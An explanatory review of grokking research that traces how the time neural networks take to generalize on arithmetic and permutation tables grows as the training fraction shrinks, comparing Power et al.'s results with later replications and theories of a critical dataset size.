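# Grokking time and the training-data fraction: the Power et al. (2022) result, its replications and its explanations

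## What Power et al. measured

Grokking is a jump in a neural network's accuracy on held-out examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*, after training small networks to complete tables of arithmetic and algebra. They found it by accident when the person training one of the networks went on vacation and forgot to stop the run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). *Grokking* also reports that the smaller the part of a table a network trained on, the longer it took to get the rest right, and that this time rose steeply.

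### Filling in a table

An operation table lists every equation a ∘ b = c for a finite set of symbols, where ∘ stands for a rule that turns two symbols into one. Addition modulo 5 makes a small example. It works like a clock face with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, so that 3 + 4 comes round to 2. The full table has 25 equations. Here are 15 of them, with ten gaps:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
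| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

The training fraction is the share of the table's equations that go into the training set, here 60%. The remaining equations, left blank in the table, form the test set. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. Unlike a human solver, though, the network receives every element as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes after 2. It can learn about a symbol only from the equations in which that symbol appears.

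A network can get the 15 visible equations right by memorizing each answer separately, but it then has only a one-in-five chance of filling each gap correctly. It can also learn a rule that produces the answers, which fills the gaps as well. Two measurements distinguish these outcomes. Memorization time is the number of steps until training accuracy first reaches 99%, and generalization time is the number of steps until held-out accuracy does. The grokking delay is generalization time minus memorization time. A step is one update of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set.

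The network was a tiny version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the symbols). It took in each equation as five tokens, a, ∘, b, = and c, and the training loss counted only errors on c. The optimizer was AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used a batch of 512 equations, or half the training set if that was smaller. Most runs stopped after 100,000 steps, whether or not the network had generalized.

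With these settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth of its value at each step, so a weight that did nothing to fit the data would halve in about 700 steps. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes training with weight decay as a combination of two pressures, one towards giving the right answer a high probability and one towards small weights. The usual measure of the weights' overall size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) plots training and test loss against this norm, and much of the later argument about grokking depends on it.

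When Power and colleagues gave as many as 3,000 training equations wrong answers, every run still reached 100% training accuracy, and in about the same time. The network had more than enough capacity to memorize the answers, so its size alone did not force it to learn a rule.

Later accounts often merge three experiments that used different settings:

| | Learning-time curve | Modular-division run | Best-accuracy curves |
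|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | product in S5 | x/y modulo 97 | a dozen or so |
| Training fraction | varied | 50% | varied |
| Weight decay | 1 | none | 1, except in a comparison of training methods |
| Budget in steps | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| What it measures | time to 99% held-out accuracy | accuracy over time | best held-out accuracy |

### The learning-time curve

Power et al. quantify the finding about data and time for only one table, the product in the permutation group S5. The elements of S5 are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other. The order matters. For example, swapping the first two objects in the row ABCDE and then reversing the row gives EDCAB, but reversing first and then swapping gives DECBA. The table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations, so one percentage point of it is 144 equations.

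Power and colleagues ran seven random seeds and took the median generalization time at each training fraction. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised that median by 40–50%. They give no rate outside this range. The increases compound, so going from 30% of the table to 25%, which removes a sixth of the training equations, would multiply the median time by 5.4 at 40% per point and by 7.6 at 50% per point.

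Memorization time stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the training set shrank, as one would expect with fewer answers to store. The grokking delay therefore grew entirely because generalization came later. In most supervised learning, cutting the data lowers a network's final accuracy, but here final accuracy stayed at 100% over a range of training fractions and the network took longer to reach it.

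Counting in steps instead of epochs slightly understates how much longer a network takes to generalize when it has less training data. With batches of 512, an epoch takes about 8.4 steps on 30% of the S5 table and 7.0 steps on 25%. A network with the smaller training set therefore trains on each equation more often in the same number of steps, and it still generalizes later.

Power and colleagues measured the 40–50% figure on S5. It is easy to mistake for a result about modular arithmetic, because they also trained networks on modular addition and much of the later literature focuses on modular arithmetic. The abstract of *Why Do You Grok?*, a theoretical analysis, calls modular addition the "originally-studied problem", and Quanta Magazine describes the discovery in terms of addition modulo 97. For the other tasks on which their networks generalized, Power and colleagues report only "a similar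 pattern of exponential increase", without rates (whether the increase is truly exponential is a separate question). The direction, at least, holds for modular arithmetic: in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), networks trained on 31% and 30% of the data took longer to generalize than one trained on about 33%.

### The modular-division run

The best-known plot of grokking shows a network learning division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Excluding division by zero, there are 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half hardly moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The held-out loss, which penalizes confident mistakes,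 got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell.

The thousandfold gap is partly due to the settings. Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for this run and allowed it a million steps, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. They found long delays typical of all their operations, but only near the smallest training fractions that still led to generalization within the step budget. With more data, the training and held-out curves ran closer together. The figure shows a single training fraction, so it cannot show how the time to generalization depends on the amount of data. Nor is this million-step run at 50% of the data a point on the S5 curve, which comes from a different task and different training settings. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) misidentifies the task in the original 50% setup as modular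 addition.

### Best accuracy within 100,000 steps

In their widest comparison, Power and colleagues trained networks on a range of operations at many training fractions and recorded the best held-out accuracy reached within 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The resulting curves do not show when the networks generalized. A low accuracy can mean either that networks would never generalize or that they needed more than 100,000 steps.

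Symmetric operations, where swapping the two inputs leaves the answer unchanged, tended to need less training data. The operations x + y, x·y, x² + y² and x² + xy + y² needed smaller fractions of the data than similar operations without the symmetry, such as x − y, x/y and x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues suspect this is partly because a transformer can learn a symmetric function by ignoring the positions of its inputs.

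Counting mirror images, such as a + b and b + a, supports them. In the small table above, copying across the diagonal fills seven of the ten gaps. For addition modulo 97, Tian and colleagues calculate that a random 30% of the equations covers 51% of the distinct pairs if order is ignored, and that a random 50% covers 75%. They then kept each equation and its mirror image on the same side of the split, so that no held-out equation had its mirror image in the training set. The training set still held half the table and the hyperparameters were the same, but held-out accuracy stayed low over ten seeds. Their runs had no weight decay, so the fractions at which their networks succeed or fail do not carry over to the default setup of Power and colleagues. Comparing the two splits still suggests that 30% of a symmetric table is more useful to a network than 30% of an asymmetric one.

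Some of the tables differ only in the names of their symbols, which gives a check on the design. Multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers renamed. Modulo 5, for instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³, so multiplying 2 by 4 to get 3 amounts to adding the exponents 1 and 2. A network that receives only bare symbols cannot tell the two operations apart. Division and subtraction are related in the same way and, as expected, networks needed about the same amount of data for each.

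On some other operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks memorized their training equations but failed to generalize within the budget at any training fraction up to 95%. Power and colleagues remark that the data is "effectively random" to such a network. An irregular definition alone does not prevent generalization, because networks did generalize on an operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even.

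*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) conjectures that networks can be trained to learn operations of the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), which transform each input separately, add the results and transform the sum. The odd-and-even operation does not seem to fit that form, so the condition looks sufficient rather than necessary. The paper also gives hand-calculated weights that let sufficiently wide networks handle arbitrary modular polynomials. Solutions to the "unlearnable" tables therefore exist, at least in networks built for the purpose, but ordinary training does not find them.

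Power and colleagues also used S5 to compare nine ways of training. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the other interventions. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less, and from this the team infers that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Noise in the updates helped too, and the learning rate had to lie within a window of about one order of magnitude. All nine methods reached 100% training accuracy in 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so they differed only in generalization. Power and colleagues measured the learning-time curve only with a weight decay of 1, so its 25–30% range is tied to that setting.

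### Compute in exchange for data

Power et al. do not explain why networks trained on fewer equations take longer to generalize. The closest they come to an explanation is a result about flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They trained many S5 networks from different seeds for the same number of steps, until about half had generalized, and found that sharper solutions tended to have lower held-out accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.80). This compares networks that had generalized with networks that had not, and does not involve the training fraction.

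Power et al. propose using extra compute to make up for missing data. In their figures, when the training set is about 25–30% of the S5 table, doubling the number of steps makes up for about two percentage points of data, or some 250 to 300 equations. Going from the usual 100,000 steps to 500,000 makes up for four to five points. Each further point takes more steps than the one before, and if there is a smallest sufficient dataset, extra steps could not make up for having less data than that. They left it to future work to test whether this also works for other kinds of data.

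## How steep the rise is, and whether it is exponential

Power and colleagues describe the rise in generalization time as exponential. Strictly, this means that each percentage point of data removed multiplies the time by the same factor, however much data is left. Other steep curves can look similar over a short range. Outside that range, the curves differ in how much time a network saves when it has plenty of data, and in whether it can generalize at all with very little.

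### Three candidate curves

Write T for generalization time in steps and f for the training fraction. Three simple forms are:

- An exponential, T ∝ e^(−sf). Removing one point of data always multiplies T by the same factor.
- A power law, T ∝ f^(−k). Halving the fraction always multiplies T by the same factor, 2^k.
- A divergence, T ∝ (f − f_c)^(−ν). T goes to infinity as f falls towards a critical fraction f_c, and a network with less data than that never generalizes.

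The S5 measurement supplies one slope: near 25–30% of the table, T rises by 40–50% per point removed. Take 45% as the slope at 27.5%. The natural logarithm of 1.45 is 0.372, so log T changes by 0.372 per point, or 37.2 per unit of f. For the exponential, that number is s. A power law has slope k/f, so k is 37.2 × 0.275, or about 10. A divergence has slope ν/(f − f_c). With ν = 1 this puts the critical fraction 2.7 points below 27.5%, at 24.8%, and with ν = 2 it puts it at 22.1%. All these curves have the same slope at 27.5%, but they make very different predictions elsewhere:

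| Curve matched to S5 at 27.5% | Slowdown from 30% to 25% | Slowdown from 27.5% to 20% | Speed-up from 27.5% to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.4 times | 16 times | 27,000 times |
| Power law, k ≈ 10 | 6.4 times | 26 times | 1,200 times |
| Divergence, ν = 1, f_c = 24.8% | 27 times | never generalizes | 11 times |
| Divergence, ν = 2, f_c = 22.1% | 7.5 times | never generalizes | 37 times |

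The reported rate implies a slowdown of 5.4–7.6 times as the training fraction falls from 30% to 25%, which counts against the divergence with ν = 1 but not the one with ν = 2. If the rate were strictly 40–50% at every percentage point, that would favour the exponential or the power law, because the ν = 2 curve rises by 31% per point at the top of the range and 81% at the bottom. But the 40–50% rate is a one-line summary of a plotted curve and is too rough to settle which form is right.

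The last column gives a firmer test. Generalization can hardly come before memorization, which took at least about 1,000 steps on S5, and the runs stopped at 500,000. Measured times can therefore differ by a factor of at most about 500. The exponential would need a factor of 27,000 and the power law 1,200, so both must flatten somewhere between 27.5% and 55%. On S5, a single exponential in T describes a stretch of about five percentage points and cannot hold across the whole table. The grokking delay could still shrink exponentially, with generalization time leveling off at memorization time as the delay nears zero.

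When training time is counted in epochs instead of steps, the slowdown from 30% to 25% becomes 6.5–9.1 times, and the exponent of a power law goes up by exactly one. The two counts are the same in full-batch training, because every step uses the whole training set.

### Wider sweeps and flatter curves

The largest sweep found a much gentler slope. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 configurations of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network without the transformer's attention mechanism, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The configurations varied in width, learning rate, weight decay and training fraction (30%, 50%, 70% or 97%). Each ran once, full-batch, for up to 150,000 steps, and Kataria defined generalization as 95% held-out accuracy. In a power law fitted to the 297 runs that generalized, T is proportional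 to f^(−2.04), so doubling the data cuts generalization time to about a quarter.

The different ranges of fractions could account for much of the gap between the exponents of 2 and 10. The S5 slope comes from near the smallest fractions that worked, while Kataria's fractions span most of the table. A curve that is steep at one end and flat elsewhere has a moderate average slope. For example, the ν = 1 divergence from the table above behaves like a power law with exponent 10 at 27.5%, but a power law fitted to its values at Kataria's four fractions has an exponent of about 2.2. This shows that a single curve can produce exponents of both 2 and 10, though the match is not evidence for this particular curve, because the networks and tasks differ.

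Dropping unfinished runs can also lower the fitted exponent. Besides 28 runs that diverged, the fit leaves out 59 that had not generalized by step 150,000. Suppose four runs on 60% of the data take 2,000, 6,000, 18,000 and 54,000 steps, and that halving the data makes each ten times slower. Two then finish, at 20,000 and 60,000 steps, and the other two reach the 150,000-step limit first. The geometric mean of the finished runs increases by a factor of only 3.3, not 10, so the apparent exponent drops from 3.3 to 1.7.

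Kataria's regression includes weight decay, learning rate and width, which corrects for part of this bias. But 27% of the variation in log T remains unexplained, and the cap also removes runs that are slow for those unexplained reasons. Song and Ye (2026) point out in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that leaving out unfinished runs shortens the average but does not by itself determine how the error varies along a curve. Here that depends on how many of the 59 runs had little data.

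One hint is that Kataria's exponent shrinks from 2.15 to 1.88 as the required accuracy rises from 85% to 99% and fewer runs qualify. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which treats an unfinished run as one that takes longer than 150,000 steps. Its coefficients had the same signs as the regression's, but that doesn't confirm the size of the exponent. The exponent also varies with weight decay, since the training fraction mattered more when weight decay was weak.

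Smaller transformer sweeps show both ends of the curve. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Near the smallest training sets that worked, it needed about 3,500 steps to generalize. With more data, the time fell to about 500 steps, roughly what the network needed to memorize the training set, so it could hardly fall further. With 1,000 or 1,500 of the 12,769 sums, held-out accuracy stayed below 50%.

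Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, found a similar pattern for addition modulo 97, using a simplified one-layer transformer and full-batch training. When trained on 15% of the table, the model made no progress on held-out sums in 25,000 epochs. With 30%, it fitted the training set in about 200 steps and reached 100% held-out accuracy at step 9,100. With 45%, the delay was still visible, but the training and held-out accuracy curves had similar shapes.

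Hu and colleagues also ran the original code of Power and colleagues, which uses a two-layer network and a different encoding, and held-out accuracy began to rise only when they trained on around 40% of the data. The steep part of the curve can therefore move even when the operation stays the same. Hu and colleagues' MLP did not grok, which they suggest may be because they trained it without weight decay. Kataria's MLPs had weight decay, and most generalized.

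Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extends to ordinary text, using IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. To delay generalization, they multiplied the initial weights by ten and used weak weight decay. The transition was smoother than in arithmetic. On IMDB, generalization time rose with the amount of data and then stayed at around 400,000 steps, while final accuracy improved from about 67% to 80%. On Yelp, generalization time rose and then fell, and cutting the data from 100% to 10% lowered performance by about 5%. So on reviews, unlike on S5, less data lowered the final accuracy, and extra training steps did not make up for it.

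### Less data also means faster memorization

The amount of data affects memorization time as well as generalization time. Song and Ye measured memorization on its own by training small transformers on random labels, which have no rule to learn. They estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, and used this to calculate the share of capacity, c, that each dataset would fill. Across networks and datasets, memorization time roughly followed a single curve, 12 × e^(11.1c) epochs, for c between 0.02 and 0.51. By this formula, a dataset that fills 40% of a network's capacity takes about 1,000 epochs to memorize, and a dataset half that size takes about 110.

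Less data therefore lengthens the delay both by speeding up memorization and by slowing generalization. How much the faster memorization matters depends on the size of the network. By Song and Ye's estimate, which may not carry over exactly, 30% of the S5 table would fill only about a tenth of the capacity of the network that Power and colleagues used. Going down to 25% would then reduce the number of steps to memorization by about 30%. Memorization took at most 10,000 steps, so the reduction is at most 3,000 steps, while generalization takes five to eight times longer.

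In other settings, the speed of memorization can determine whether there is a delay. Song and Ye trained networks of many sizes on half of the division table modulo 197, and no size showed a delay in every seed. When they cut the training fraction to 40%, 30% and 25%, consistent delays appeared, starting at about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 parameters respectively. With less to memorize, smaller networks could fit the training set before they learned the rule.

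The memorization formula also has a cut-off problem, because it is based only on runs that finished within 5,000 epochs. At c = 0.49 it predicts about 2,700 epochs, but two runs that were allowed more epochs took 10,416 and 11,724. At c = 0.56 and 0.60, networks had not memorized their data after 30,000 epochs. The true curve may be steeper than exponential at high c, and Song and Ye say that their runs cannot show whether it diverges.

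Song and Ye also measured how fast the generalizing solution grows when a network trains on 30%, 50% or 70% of the division table modulo 113. A trained network relies on a few periodic patterns in its representation of the numbers. Before held-out accuracy reached 99%, these patterns strengthened at a rate roughly proportional to f^4.28. If the time needed is inversely proportional to that rate, generalization time goes as f^(−4.3) in epochs, or about f^(−3.3) in steps. That lies between Kataria's exponent and the S5 one. But they ran only one seed per fraction, and the fits covered different intervals. Song and Ye call the result a descriptive slope that cannot single out one explanation of generalization time.

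### Fraction, number of equations and size of the table

Cutting the training fraction of a table also cuts the number of training equations. Changing the size of the table while keeping the fraction fixed separates the two. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained two-layer transformers on half of the addition table for moduli p from 31 to 101, with 12 seeds each. The delay closely followed −3,800 × ln(1 − 21/p) steps. This gives about 4,300 steps for modulus 31 and 890 for modulus 101, so the same training fraction can produce very different delays in tables of different sizes. With moduli 11, 13 and 17, networks did not generalize within 50,000 steps.

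The number of equations does not explain the difference either. Half the table has about 480 sums for modulus 31 and 5,100 for modulus 101. Schiffman kept the modulus at 31 and enlarged the training set in two ways. One network learned several separate copies of the table, each with its own symbols. Another learned a single table in which every number had two or three interchangeable names. If the number of examples set the delay, the delay should have fallen by a factor of two to four. Instead, it was 18–34% above the value predicted for modulus 31 with the separate copies, and 10–16% below it with the interchangeable names.

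Schiffman's explanation is that a larger modulus allows more equivalent periodic patterns for computing the answer, and that weight decay spreads the computation over all of them, which together bring the network to the generalizing solution sooner. The delay could instead depend on how many distinct training sums include each number. The two controls don't rule this out, because that count is about 31 in both, as in the original table, but about 101 for modulus 101.

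*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports another modulus sweep, in which the mean delay fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127. Between moduli 53 and 89, generalization time fell by 379 steps, from 2,336 to 1,957, and memorization time rose by the same amount, from 250 to 629, so half of the drop in the delay over that range came from slower memorization. A curve for the delay can therefore be much steeper than the curve for generalization time in the same runs, and the two should not be compared directly.

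### A model with an exact solution

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, derive the form of the curve in a much simpler setting, where a linear "student" learns to copy a fixed linear "teacher" from N random examples, each a list of d numbers. The student's error shrinks quickly in directions where the training examples vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. When N is much larger than d, the examples cover all directions about equally. As N falls towards d, some directions get very little coverage, and errors there persist. These errors hardly affect the training loss, because the training examples barely vary in those directions, but they count fully on new examples. The training loss therefore reaches any given low level before the loss on new examples does.

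With r = d/N and learning rate η, the delay is approximately

−ln(1 − √r) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

Near r = 1 this grows as 1/(1 − r)², times a logarithmic factor, so it diverges with ν = 2. With lists of 1,000 numbers, cutting the examples from 2,000 to 1,111 makes the delay about 80 times longer, and cutting them to 1,010 multiplies it by about another 190. With fewer than 1,000 examples and no weight decay, the student never generalizes perfectly. In another solvable model, from *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022), more training examples also shorten the expected delay.

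*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) applies the idea of a divergence to the experiments of Power and colleagues. It argues that their networks generalize perfectly only above a critical training fraction, and that training is slow near that fraction for the same general reason as in simpler models with a critical point. This is an argument by analogy, and the original runs cannot confirm it because their training length was capped. Levi and colleagues are more cautious about their own formula. It depends on the statistics of their random inputs, and they do not expect it to hold unchanged in other settings.

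Levi and colleagues also warn that accuracy can jump while the loss declines smoothly and nothing special happens to the student. This is because a prediction in their model counts as correct once its error falls below a chosen tolerance. For operation tables, the warning applies to the measured times, which depend on the accuracy level chosen, as Kataria's shifting exponent illustrates. It applies less well to the jump itself. Held-out loss in the modular-division run rose for about 100,000 steps before it fell, and they list such reversals among the things their model does not capture.

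## Is there a smallest dataset that suffices?

Many papers on grokking give a critical dataset size, below which a network does not generalize. They do not all mean the same thing by it, because a training set can be too small in three different ways:

- **Identification threshold.** The equations may not contain enough information to determine how the symbols relate to each other.
- **Efficiency threshold.** The equations may determine the rule, but memorizing them may take smaller weights than applying it, so that training with weight decay ends in memorization.
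- **Budget threshold.** The network may still be on its way to the rule when the experiment stops.

All three thresholds look the same in a plot of final accuracy, but longer training gets a network past only the budget threshold.

### Too little data to determine the rule

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues calculate an identification threshold for a toy model of ordinary addition, without the wrap-around of modular arithmetic. The network gives each symbol k a position x_k (its embedding), adds the positions of the two inputs and passes the total to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Since a + b and b + a give the same total, they count as one pair.

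Suppose the training set contains both 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, and the decoder never gives the same answer for two different sums of positions. A network can then fit both examples only if x₀ + x₃ = x₁ + x₂, where xᵢ is the position of symbol i. When the positions are points in a plane, this makes the four symbols the corners of a parallelogram. Enough such constraints force all the symbols onto an evenly spaced line. A network trained on 6 + 8 then also gets 5 + 9 right, because x₅ + x₉ = x₆ + x₈.

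To estimate how long this takes, Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with a simpler "effective loss":

ℓ = [average of (x_i + x_j − x_m − x_n)² over all constraints] / [sum of all x_k²]

Gradient descent on this loss shrinks each pattern of misalignment exponentially, at a rate given by an eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting the whole line or changing its spacing breaks no constraint. The next smallest, λ₃, is the slowest rate at which the symbols line up, so the time needed is proportional to 1/λ₃. If λ₃ is also zero, the data don't determine the arrangement, and the symbols may never line up.

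The symbols 0 to 3 make an example small enough to work by hand. They form ten pairs, and only the sums 2, 3 and 4 can be made in two ways, so there are three possible constraints. Up to a common factor, the rates are:

| Training pairs | Constraints | λ₃ | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3), (1,2), (0,2) | x₀ + x₃ = x₁ + x₂ | 0 | never |
| the same and (1,1) | also x₀ + x₂ = 2x₁ | 1.38 | 1 |
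| the same and (1,3), (2,2) | also x₁ + x₃ = 2x₂ | 2.0 | 0.69 |

With three pairs, the positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 satisfy the only constraint without being evenly spaced. Adding (1,1) rules them out and forces even spacing. The last constraint follows from the other two, so it adds no information, yet it raises the slowest rate by 45%. In this model, redundant data shorten the wait by strengthening the correction of a pattern of misalignment that the other constraints correct only weakly. This directly explains why less data means a longer wait, and it resembles the linear model of Levi and colleagues, where errors persist in directions that the examples barely cover.

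The example is about how the symbols are arranged, not how accurate the network is. Even if the symbols form a perfect line, the network cannot learn the answer to 3 + 3 from training pairs if none of them has the same sum. Modular tables largely avoid this problem because every answer appears many times.

Whether a training set suffices depends on which pairs it contains as well as how many. The four pairs (0,0), (0,1), (2,3) and (3,3) impose no constraints, while the four in the table's second row fix the line. Of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten pairs, 12 still do not fix it. The threshold is therefore a range of sizes over which a random training set becomes likely to suffice. For the symbols 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues place it at around 40% of the 55 pairs, or 22 pairs. A full table lists a + b and b + a separately, so a random sample of about a quarter of its 100 equations covers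 that many distinct pairs.

Liu and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks by counting the steps until 95% of the possible parallelograms had formed. The networks also showed a transition at about 40%, above which more data meant fewer steps. The predicted and measured times agreed only in their trend. The theory also does not predict that the time diverges smoothly for a table of fixed size. There are finitely many training sets, so λ₃ has a smallest positive value, which gives the longest finite wait, and from there λ₃ jumps to zero.

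The calculation assumes an ideal decoder, but real decoders can work even when the embeddings don't form a line. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the six pairs in the table's last row, some ended up with fewer parallelograms than the data implied, especially if the decoder learned fast, so enough data did not guarantee the right arrangement. On the group of permutations of three objects, accuracy was higher than the parallelograms could account for, so networks have some other way to generalize. The measure also breaks down for embeddings with many dimensions, because a network can arrange them in a line along one dimension and ignore disorder in the rest.

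The amount of data a network needs also changes during training. Early on, its weights have barely moved, and it behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples in a fixed way. *Why Do You Grok?* proves a lower bound on the data needed by kernel methods that are permutation-equivariant, meaning that renaming the symbols in the training data renames them the same way in the predictions. Such a method does no better on addition than on any shuffled version of the table. For modulus p, there is a constant C such that with fewer than C × p² equations, the method's expected squared error is at least half that of always outputting zero. To do better, it needs at least a constant fraction of the table, however large the table is. The proof covers only squared error, and a network can pick the right answers while its squared error is large.

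Later, when the network has learned features suited to the task, about p^(5/3) equations suffice for high accuracy, up to constants and logarithms. As p grows, that number's share of the table falls in proportion to p^(−1/3). The paper's experiments with 2p^(5/3) equations used 41% of the table for modulus 113 and 26% for modulus 433. The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, bounded weights and confident answers on its training set. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives a smaller requirement, on the order of p log p equations, for a similar network to learn general features.

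A dataset can thus be too small for a network to generalize in the early phase but large enough in the later one. This explains why there is a delay but not how long it lasts, because *Why Do You Grok?* leaves open when a network moves from one phase to the other.

### Too little data for the rule to be cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues derive an efficiency threshold in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). A circuit, in their sense, is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into output scores. It is efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. Their argument has five steps:

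1. After a network has fitted its training set, larger scores for the right answers still lower the loss, but weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. Training therefore favours the circuit that gives more score for the same norm.
2. A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every new equation, so the norm it needs for a given score grows with the training set.
3. A circuit that applies the rule already gets new equations right, so its cost stays the same.
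4. For a handful of equations, memorizing is cheaper.
5. The two costs must therefore cross at some size, D_crit. Well above it the general circuit wins, and well below it the memorizing one does.

A delay also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues support this with earlier measurements of networks during training, but they list the cause of the slower learning as an open question.

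They tested the two claims about the required norm on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to find. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of equations, as predicted. To isolate the general circuit, they selected networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the periodic patterns that solve modular addition. In these networks, the required norm did not depend on the amount of data. But the networks came from large training sets, so assuming that the norm stays constant near D_crit is an extrapolation. The required norm also varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing circuits needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

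The argument implies that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until their accuracy was perfect, then continued on a subset. On small subsets, accuracy on the removed equations fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking. The drop occurred at nearly the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. They had also predicted this, because stronger decay penalizes norm equally in both circuits and so does not change which one needs less of it. Most of the nine other tasks they tried gave similar results.

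Ungrokking is better evidence for a real minimum than a run that never generalizes, because ungrokked networks had already learned the rule before moving away from it.

Near D_crit, where neither circuit has much of an advantage, training might settle on a mixture of the two and reach middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 equations (12–16% of the 12,769 in the table). At least six runs clearly ended that way. Others hovered at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One run, on 1,532 equations, rose to about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then reached 100%.

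These results also show that D_crit depends on a network's starting weights. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 equations, while networks that started with the rule still had about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If only the efficiency of two fixed circuits mattered, the starting point would make no difference. On small training sets, the networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than those trained from scratch, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

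The smallest sufficient dataset also depends on the size of the network. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers of different widths on the same task, with 11 seeds per setting. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 equations to reach near-perfect held-out accuracy, and networks of width 32 needed about 4,000. They also saw semi-grokking with datasets up to roughly 1,000 equations smaller than these. But they inferred the critical dataset size from accuracy at the end of training, so part of the difference could be because narrower networks learn more slowly.

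Circuit efficiency predicts which solution the network ends up with but not how long it takes to get there, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the rise in generalization time as "super-exponential" and leave it unexplained. One could extend the theory by arguing that, near D_crit, switching circuits lowers the loss so little that training only weakly favors the switch. That might explain the runs that stalled for millions of epochs. It is less convincing for the earlier learning-time curves, because Varma and colleagues put D_crit well below the smallest datasets on which anyone had previously shown grokking, so waiting times were already climbing at sizes where the general circuit should have had a clear advantage.

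The theory also requires weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their modular-division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a similar bias even without weight decay, in which case their theory would be incomplete rather than wrong.

### Too little data for the budget

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the critical size for modular addition and subtraction at 25% of the table and say that generalization is impossible below it. Their evidence comes from one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 107. The networks did not generalize with 25% of the data or less, and with 20% they still had not after 30,000 iterations, twice the usual budget.

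Other experiments show that this threshold depends on the training budget. The run by Varma and colleagues on 12% of a table took about 600 times as long as Singh and colleagues allowed. A closer comparison is *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), which reports on five one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. All five generalized, but only after 32,000 to 80,000 steps, so all would have counted as failures if training had stopped at 30,000. The studies use different networks and loss functions, so their times are not directly comparable, but 20% can clearly be enough for a transformer.

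The same caution applies to the critical dataset size that Zhu and colleagues reported for modular addition, below which their transformer only memorized its training equations.

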